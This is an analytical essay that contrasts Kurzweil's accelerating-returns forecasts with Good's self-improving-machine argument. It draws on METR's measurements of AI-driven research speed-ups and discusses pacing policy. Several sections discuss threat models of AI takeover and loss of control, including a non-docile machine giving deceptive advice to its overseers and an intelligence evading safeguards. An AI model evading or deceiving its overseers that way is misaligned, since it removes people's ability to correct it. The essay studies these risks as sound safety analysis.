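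The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This agrees with Kurzweil's claim that success attracts resources, but it counts against the idea that better tools alone are enough to keep chips improving.

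This finding is compatible with a self-improvement loop, though people often cite it as evidence against runaway progress. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. At that rate, progress would have accelerated if the designers had run on their own chips, as in Yudkowsky's example. Davidson and colleagues likewise report that each doubling of all hardware research went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer if only the thinking part of the research doubles, since chip research also needs laboratories and factories.

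### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that an AI will pass a Turing test by 2029. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on this, under rules he calls much harder than other versions of the test. Each judge interviews every candidate for two hours.

AI has already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Two hours with a determined judge is much harder, but with three years left the forecast looks good.

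In 2024 Kurzweil added that an AI at this level would far exceed the best humans in most fields. By late 2026 this is true in some fields but not others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them with skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat those people on coding and optimization. The models did worse on work that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

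Kurzweil's hardware forecast has done less well. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023. The scale of his 2024 chart stops at a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000, so every machine on it falls short of the forecast by a factor of at least 20. Kurzweil could close the gap with the hundredfold discount that the old forecast allowed for neural-network calculations. But if the chart already includes chips designed for neural networks, he would be counting the discount twice.

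A correct forecast of human-level AI by 2029 would be impressive, since many critics thought it absurd in 1999. But it would not favor Kurzweil's argument over Good's, because both allow for human-level AI by then. They differ about the years afterwards, for which Kurzweil predicts a long consolidation.

### How fast AI systems are improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long people take. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

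The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record since 2019, and 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
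|---|---|---|
| Whole record from 2019 (January 2026) | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| Latest pace (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Shrinking doubling times could be the start of a hyperbolic curve, or progress could have jumped once to a faster exponential pace and stayed there. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an exponential with a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fits much better.

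The later record looks more like a jump in the growth rate. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of computing budgets. By November growth had not slowed. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is also 10-fold a year, so growth had not clearly sped up either, during a year in which AI took over much more of the research. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks after finding that the old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

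The research group Epoch AI also found a speed-up in a broader measure, an index that combines many tests of AI capabilities. The best score on the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. When Epoch AI checked other measures, it found no speed-up on a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

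The pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 without much of a self-improvement loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company, which makes the Claude models, were then using chatbots for things like short pieces of code, so AI can hardly have caused the jump by doing the research. Kurzweil could describe this as a new paradigm replacing an older one, although his law predicts a smooth curve across such changes rather than a sudden bend.

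The trend in prices is steadier. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model scored as well for 0.04 cents per question. Across the five tests, the cost fell by 47 percent per quarter.

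Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the fall in price. At Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time, it would cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which leaves a factor of nearly 8 for better software and lower profit margins. If AI had been greatly speeding up software research, the price should have fallen faster in recent years than before. But in Roodman and Bye's coarser data, it seems to have fallen at about the same rate since November 2021.

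This is only weak evidence against a loop, because prices also depend on competition. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. The evidence is also weak because their measure tracks the cost of repeating an old achievement, and a loop might matter more for new ones.

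### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's share of the work. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's production code, as Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that its AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

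Thomas Kwa of METR estimated in a July 2026 analysis that eight times as much code yields about 2.5 times as much research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI does not help with the other half. In a standard economic formula, research output is then proportional to the square root of code output, so it would rise about 2.8 times. Kwa lowers this figure because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

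The true figure could be lower. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand, and much of it is worth little.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In the same trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer models because too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

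Faster researchers do not speed up AI development by the same factor, because they also need computers for their experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the available computing power. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.7 times as fast.

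### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence for a partial loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

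The baseline matters because it starts just before the April 2024 jump and so already includes most of the faster pace that followed. On the main index, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. This is what one would expect from Good's argument but not from an argument based on spending alone.

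Most of the evidence is secret, which is a serious weakness. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can see the 80 percent estimate but cannot check the reasons for it.

The public record is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no other change of pace. The acceleration is plain when the unreleased models are included. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling the gains behind the Mythos jump "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. So any self-improvement loop seems to have added to an acceleration that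 was already under way.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. A loop could produce this difference if Anthropic's AI helped its own researchers more than rival systems helped theirs. But METR offers two other explanations. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

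Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
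2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the amount of compute stays on its old path, labor must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about 10 times.

Anthropic employees informally report a boost of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's result, though such reports have been badly wrong before. Kwa's much lower figure of 2.5 covers the second quarter of 2026, so some of the gap may be real improvement by October. Kwa also leaves out any help with work other than code. But a fourfold rise in a few months would be remarkable, and AI may also account for less of the doubled pace than METR thinks.

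### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research, is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues give two sets of estimates for r. Epoch AI compared research effort with efficiency gains in several areas of AI software and found values from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted for factors including gains that efficiency does not capture, and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

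These ranges are too wide to settle much. The table shows how long software would take to become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if AI did all the research, the first doubling took three months, and twice as much research effort made progress twice as fast.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
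| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 8 months |

Both values of r are within the published range, but neither row is believable as a forecast. The bottom row's tenth doubling would take about a day, while companies need about three months to train a leading model. People would add more computers long before the top row's 4,500 years had passed.

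Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that software progress alone would accelerate, and about a 75 percent chance if AI also automated research on chips. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also rely on data from years when people did the research, and nobody yet knows how well a large number of AI researchers could replace human ones.

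### Progress at fixed compute

For the industry as a whole, shorter doubling times are compatible with both views, because spending and automation have risen together. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. With more revenue, companies can buy more compute. In Kurzweil's equations, rising spending makes growth faster than exponential, so he could explain the acceleration without AI systems contributing to the research.

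Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. That is nearly as much as the whole contribution of AI assistance on Kwa's central estimate. Growth in compute could explain an acceleration, but only if the growth rate itself were rising.

The most useful measurement would therefore be progress at fixed compute. Each quarter, a company could give its researchers the same amount of compute for experiments, then train a model with a fixed compute budget and record how much better it was than the last. The company would also record how much of the research AI had done. This resembles Yudkowsky's test of giving chip designers better computers and changing nothing else.

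If Kurzweil's equations are right, progress should return to ordinary exponential growth when spending stops rising, and its doubling time should stay the same as AI takes over more of the work. In a self-improvement loop, progress would speed up as AI's share of the work rose. But some of that acceleration would be temporary, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. Even with r below 1, progress would speed up during the changeover and then slow down. The evidence would be decisive only after AI was doing nearly all the research, because doubling times could then keep shrinking only if r was above 1.

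A company could get some evidence sooner of whether its AI models speed up research, without holding its budget fixed. It could compare teams that have the same compute but different models, or stop some teams from using its newest model for a few weeks. It would have to judge the results by what the research achieved, since the amount of code and the researchers' impressions can both mislead. Only the AI companies have the computers and unreleased models for such experiments, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

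## Why the two mechanisms imply different dangers

Besides affecting the speed of progress, a self-improvement loop could change who owns the most capable machines, how much warning everyone else gets, and whether people can fix a mistake before it carries over to the next machine.

Suppose two companies improve their AI along the same curve, with one always three months behind the other. If the curve is exponential and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 percent ahead. If the curve is hyperbolic, so that capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the formula reaches infinity, the lead grows. The leader is 12.5 percent ahead with two years left, twice as capable as its rival with three months left, and four times as capable with one month left.

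A three-month gap is realistic. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the leader's advantage would keep growing only if research returns stayed above 1 and rivals could not copy or steal its improvements. Good's argument does not establish either condition, so a single dominant machine is a possible outcome but does not follow from the argument.

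Kurzweil's trend gives decades of warning, because anyone can extend the curve and read off a date. A hyperbolic curve gives less warning, because it looks almost the same as a double exponential until late. If a feedback loop started gradually, people who measure AI's share of the research could still detect it early, and METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic may be such a warning.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when people design each generation of machines than in a self-improvement loop, where a faulty machine designs its successor. People can notice a fault in one generation and leave it out of the next.

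### Kurzweil's case for defense

Kurzweil argues that strong AI is emerging from many separate efforts and will become part of the whole economy, and eventually of people's bodies and brains. He does not expect any single machine or company to hold it. An attacker would then face many defenders with machines about as good as its own.

Kurzweil also expects defenses to improve along with the dangers, and his best example is the computer virus. When the first viruses appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers answered each new virus with better protection, without a central plan or much regulation, and the damage has remained a small fraction of the benefit. He gives a similar example from medicine, saying that sequencing HIV took fifteen years, whereas researchers sequenced the SARS virus within 31 days of the outbreak.

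In both examples, the attack left defenders able to respond, and they caught up. Kurzweil's calculation shows how little time defenders might have against nanobots, robots no larger than a blood cell. A nanobot that copied itself every 100 seconds would need about 130 doublings to consume all living matter on Earth. In theory that takes about three and a half hours, though spreading around the globe would take weeks. If the nanobots first spread out thinly and then multiplied, they could finish in about 90 minutes. Kurzweil concludes that defensive nanobots would have to be in place beforehand, and he accepts that people cannot rely on trial and error when a mistake could end the human race.

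The law of accelerating returns predicts better technology of every kind, for attack as well as defense, so it does not guarantee that defenders will be ahead when they need to be. Kurzweil does not assume they will be. He calls defense a race and has urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it.

### The dispute with Bill Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed about future technology after Kurzweil gave him a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a cover story for *Wired* in 2000, Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The story caused an uproar, and Kurzweil cites a count of about ten thousand articles discussing it.

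Many readers thought Joy wanted people to give up whole fields of technology, which Kurzweil calls "broad relinquishment". Kurzweil objects that this would abandon people whom the technology could cure or lift out of poverty, and that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce it. He thinks research would continue underground even then, so the least responsible people would have most of the expertise, while responsible scientists could not develop defenses.

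Joy told Kurzweil that he had only ever wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous. They largely agree on that point. Both oppose publishing the genomes of dangerous viruses and would restrict nanobots that can copy themselves in nature. Kurzweil makes exceptions for space probes and for a planetary immune system of defensive nanobots. Joy objects that such a system might attack the world it is supposed to defend, as the body's immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. Kurzweil answers that people are still better off with an immune system than without one.

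Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment is strong for research that small groups can do in secret. It is weaker for the most advanced AI, which a few companies train in large data centers that are hard to hide. Kurzweil also says that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. If he is right, the decades of warning that a smooth trend provides are of limited use, because those who see the danger coming cannot stop without ruining themselves economically.

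### What Kurzweil concedes about AI

Kurzweil expects each new technology to protect people from the one before, with nanobots defeating engineered viruses and strong AI defeating hostile nanobots. No later technology protects people from AI, and he writes that "unfriendly" AI will be an even greater threat to human existence.

Kurzweil describes a safeguard for nanobots called the broadcast architecture. A nanobot would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil thinks an intelligent machine would easily get around such barriers. "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control", he writes, so he offers no technical plan for AI. His proposal, which he admits is vague, is that people foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society today so that future machines will reflect those values.

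Kurzweil also argues that an open market, in which customers accept or reject each small step, gives technology the best chance of reflecting human values. Customers can reject a product that serves them badly, but they have no say over a model that a company uses only for its own research, and a self-improvement loop could run entirely on such models.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, disputes the claim that a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one. He argues that it would do so only if it wanted to, so he proposes designing machines that do not want to. Because some people would build other kinds of machines anyway, he suggests using the well-behaved ones to find and eliminate those machines.

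This applies Kurzweil's own defense strategy to AI, and it works only if somebody first builds an AI that people can trust. Kurzweil comes close to saying so in an imaginary conversation, where he predicts that strong AI will protect people from hostile nanobots. When Ned Ludd adds, "Assuming it's on our side," Kurzweil replies, "Indeed."

### Whether merging solves the control problem

Kurzweil's main reason for optimism is that people will merge with AI. He expects it to reflect human values "because it will be us".

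Kurzweil's timing is a problem because he expects human-level machines some years before people can connect their brains to computers. During those years, people would have to control the machines in some other way.

Merging would not settle who is in control, either. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of a person's mind to become far more powerful than the biological part. If the more powerful part serves the person's aims, somebody has already worked out how to make a greater intelligence serve a lesser one. If it does not, the connection gives it direct access to the person's brain. Molly, the character from 2004, worries that malicious software could take over the nanobots in her body, and Kurzweil concedes there will be a "nervous standoff" with the people who write it.

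Part of Kurzweil's argument is only a matter of definition. He counts any intelligence that derives from human civilization as human, so by his definition humanity stays in charge whatever happens to biological people. Ned Ludd objects that this is like calling people bacteria because people evolved from bacteria. It is a good objection, because descending from single-celled organisms doesn't stop people from killing bacteria with antibiotics.

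In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that superhuman intelligences will seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological, and that meeting those people's wishes will take only a trivial part of the machines' thinking. But being able to help people with so little effort would not give the machines a reason to do it.

Hibbard asks which people Kurzweil means by "us". The wealthy and powerful would merge first, and Hibbard fears that unregulated competition would make the gaps in intelligence between people wider than those between people and their pets. He adds that "we" also build and control nuclear weapons, so the same reasoning would leave those unregulated.

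Merging could still make people better at supervising machines if implants improved users' memory and speed of thought without making decisions for them. But users would have to control the implants from the start, so merging assumes a solution to much of the problem it is supposed to solve.

### Good's first machine

In Good's argument, people must make sure the first ultraintelligent machine is docile before it starts designing others. If they fail, they will have to correct machines that surpass them at every intellectual activity, including deception.

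Under Good's proviso, the machine must tell people how to control it. If the machine were not docile, it could give false advice, and people might not be able to tell. Its advice can therefore improve their control only if they already control it well enough to trust what it tells them. Good's 1959 report avoids this difficulty because there he wants people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, though he does not say how.

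Good also expected problems from machines that work as intended. Barrat quotes Good's 1962 prediction that they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots. The machines would then need to offer political and economic advice to offset these problems.

Good's 1965 paper contains reasons both to hurry and to wait. He claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this claim with the nuclear arms race and other dangers of the time. But people also need time to make the machine docile. Another year of preparation is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the machine by more than the risk of some other catastrophe during that year, but Good did not estimate either risk.

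Good later became more pessimistic. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short autobiography in the third person for the occasion. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good recalled his claim about human survival and suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

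Good had allowed for disaster since 1959, but he came to think it more likely. Barrat, who had thought of Good as an optimist like Kurzweil, calls this a U-turn, which overstates the change. Good's reason was rivalry between countries, and he did not say that a docile machine was impossible. Kurzweil also thinks competition will keep people from stopping, but he expects the result to be good.

### Slow loss of control and fast success

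A slow takeoff can also be dangerous, because people can lose control gradually. Kurzweil argues that the new technologies are inevitable partly because they will arrive through hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself". If each step looks benign, people might never find one worth refusing, even if the steps together left them powerless.

Kurzweil gave an early example in 2005, when he wrote that if all the world's AI systems stopped working, banks would close and most transportation and communications would fail, and that this had not been true a decade before. Within ten years, people had lost the ability to switch off their AI systems without a disaster, though nobody had chosen this and the systems were not intelligent enough to resist. In 2001 Kurzweil had predicted that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand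 on the plug.

A fast self-improvement loop could go well if the first machine is docile and each machine passes its docility on. The risk then depends on the number of generations. Suppose each machine has a 99 percent chance of giving its successor the intended aims. Gains of 10 percent per generation compound to more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. The chance that no machine has failed by then is about 61 percent, whether the 49 generations take one year or fifty. Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to check and correct each machine.

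Even a docile machine could be dangerous if people misused it. If a self-improvement loop gave one company or government a large lead, its docile machines could make it too powerful for anyone else to resist. A slower takeoff would probably spread the power more widely, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse it.

### A wait between one model and the next

A policy can slow the loop without slowing the trend in computing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve AI more slowly, to give work on risks time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" that would make a company wait, after training a much more capable model, before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency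 could lengthen it. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company may lengthen the period later. Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

If people did all the research, the waiting period would delay nothing. It matters more as AI does more of the work and the cycles get shorter. If research stopped during the wait, 60 days would stretch a six-month cycle to about eight months and a one-month cycle to about three.

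A fixed delay would also keep hyperbolic growth from reaching infinity. If the growth rate in dW/dt = W^a depends on what W was 60 days earlier, W stays finite at every date and grows roughly as a double exponential, the shape Kurzweil expects.

In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because the previous model is only slightly behind. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend, a model from 60 days ago can do tasks about two-thirds as long as the newest model can.

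Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates are not independent. Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers per hour to 85.

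Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", but it works more like the delayed neutrons in the Chicago reactor of 1942, which slowed the reaction enough for people to control it. Control rods absorb neutrons, so each generation of neutrons produces a smaller next one. A waiting period slows the process without making any improvement smaller.

These forecasts estimate only how long the wait would delay superintelligence. The wait would also let people test a model before it helps design its successor, and catch a fault before it spreads. That could be valuable even if the wait delayed superintelligence by only a few months. But two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault, and somebody has to be able to extend the wait if the tests go badly. Amodei's other principles include independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

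Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow the trend whether people or machines do the research. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, halving the computing power would cut the pace of research by about 27 percent even if people did all the work. A cap would also slow a self-improvement loop, since AIs doing research need chips to run on. But it would not stop the loop if the software kept becoming more efficient on the same chips.

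International competition, which made Good pessimistic in 1998, limits both policies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland expects the two countries would have to reach an agreement.

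## How readers came to treat the two arguments as one

Many readers think there is only one argument for a singularity because they came across Kurzweil's and Good's ideas under the same name, often in the same article or at the same conference.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, studied self-improving AI. According to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), the institute defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Kurzweil defined it by the speed and depth of technological change. Neither definition mentions machines that design machines, and Good never used the word "singularity". But readers who saw the word on the cover of Kurzweil's book and in the institute's name could easily assume that both meant the same event.

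Kurzweil encouraged a broad reading of the term "Singularity". In a 2001 summary of the book he was writing, he included Good in the term's history and said that "the Singularity has many faces", one of which is "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". An exponential curve has no such phase. On ordinary axes it looks steep near the end of the chart, whether the chart ends in 2000 or 2045, and on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Kurzweil's phrase makes steady doubling sound like the sudden event Good described.

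The summary, which opens by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it, reached the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, in February 2001. A subscriber named Hal admitted that the promise had "hooked" him and called the text "a pretty good essay anyway". Molloy (2001) then posted the text to the list in case it disappeared from the Internet. Neither commented on Good. The messages show one way that readers came across Good's argument, as a single sentence in a long case for exponential growth, but two short messages cannot show that anyone confused the two arguments.

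### Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the keynote speaker. The sponsors included the Singularity Institute and Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list, describes the singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades". It then quotes Kurzweil's definition, which concerns only the pace and effects of change, and lists Yudkowsky's topic as how to shape "the intelligence explosion". A newcomer would have had no reason to think the two speakers meant different events.

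Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the second Summit, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* says the event regularly drew more than 800. Hanson, who spoke at one of the Summits, complained about the program in Overcoming Bias' *Singularity PR Dupes?*. He expected only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and one other speaker to address the controversial claims directly, all in favor. With so few critics on the program, the differences between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were easy to miss.

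Kurzweil's formal role at the institute was smaller than it appeared. Joshua Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, writes that Kurzweil served on its board in varying capacities until 2010. A 2011 copy of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute* still listed him as a director, just after saying that the institute advocated the ideas of Good and Vinge. But Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied in the comments on Fox's post that Kurzweil had probably attended one board meeting at most. Muehlhauser, who had not been there himself, concluded from the minutes that a miscommunication had left Kurzweil unaware for most of that time that he was on the board. If he is right, the Summits did far more than the board to connect Kurzweil with the institute.

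Outsiders saw advocates of the two arguments as allies. The blog Weird Things (2009) criticized how Kurzweil and his partners made money from their forecasts, and Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, wrote a rebuttal.

Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, which teaches people to use fast-improving technologies. In December 2012 it bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's name. One paragraph of its announcement credits the institute with founding the Summit, and another credits Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel (Singularity University, 2012). In the same announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The Summits probably contributed to this, since Fox says most speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research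 Institute, saying it did so "to avoid brand confusion" (MIRI, 2013).

### Kurzweil's dates for Good's event

In February 2011 the singularity reached the cover of *Time* with Lev Grossman's profile of Kurzweil, *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*. Grossman's definition of the singularity, quoted in The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011), concerns the speed of technological change. But when he explains where the idea came from, he writes that it is not "wholly new" and quotes Good's 1965 argument. He later introduces Kurzweil's forecasts with "Here's what the exponential curves told him" and gives 2045 as the date. Kurzweil got that date from a threshold for total computing power, and Good's argument gives no date, but readers could easily conclude that the curves give a date for Good's explosion.

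Wikipedia made a similar connection. In January 2013, its article *Technological singularity* said that Kurzweil chose 2045 by comparing the power of computers with that of all human brains. The next paragraph raised the question of whether "an intelligence explosion of this kind" would be beneficial or harmful. Another version of the article appeared at the address "Intelligence explosion", so readers who looked up Good's term got an article about the singularity in general.

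The broadcaster Glenn Beck went further and used Kurzweil's trends as evidence. According to *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, Beck drew on the work of people at the Singularity Institute, but he also repeated Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. He answered Kurzweil's critics by citing research at the Santa Fe Institute that found technological progress to be exponential or faster. That research covers a period when people designed the technology, so it supports at most Kurzweil's curves, not Good's intelligence explosion.

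Even Chalmers, a philosopher who had set out Good's argument carefully, could put the case in terms of hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that once AI systems match people in level and speed, and hardware speeds keep doubling, it is "just obvious" that intelligence will rise exponentially. In this version, no machine designs a better one. If the software stays the same, faster chips give the same mind more time to think, which may be very valuable but is different from the repeated redesign Good described.

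### Critics who attack only the curves

In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker presents the self-improvement loop as "the mechanism" by which Kurzweil and others expect the singularity to happen. He also says that Vinge, who cited Good as a forerunner, made "the same argument" in 1993 that Kurzweil made in 2005. Becker then spends much of the chapter attacking Kurzweil's charts. He says "the crucial flaw at the heart of Kurzweil's argument" is that exponential growth always ends.

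One of Becker's examples is the top speed of human travel. With trains, cars, planes and then rockets, it rose from about 35 miles per hour on horseback to 24,816 on Apollo 10 in 1969, and no one has gone faster since. Like the retirement of Concorde, this counts against Kurzweil's claim about new paradigms. It is much less relevant to Good's argument, because rockets, unlike the machines Good described, do not design their successors.

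Silicon transistors cannot shrink much further, as Becker argues, but a machine could still improve its software on existing chips. These improvements would also end eventually, but Good's argument only requires them to continue until machines are far ahead of people.

Becker has other objections that do apply to Good and don't depend on Kurzweil's charts. He doubts that anyone can say what it would mean for one computer to be twice as intelligent as another. He also cites a 2022 study of weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, Go and chess, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If the same is true of design work, a self-improvement loop would need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain.

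Other critics kept to the argument they were answering. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson accepts that people may eventually build superintelligent machines but complains that Kurzweil sees exponential curves "everywhere he looks". Allen and Greaves, in their exchange with Kurzweil, mainly doubt that anyone will understand the brain by 2045. Such a delay would postpone Good's first machine but would not rule out the machine improving on itself.

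The reverse is not true. Kurzweil's forecast relies on Good's loop, so a proof that machines cannot design better machines would damage both arguments.

### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky tried to separate the arguments in September 2007. In an essay for the Singularity Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

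| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
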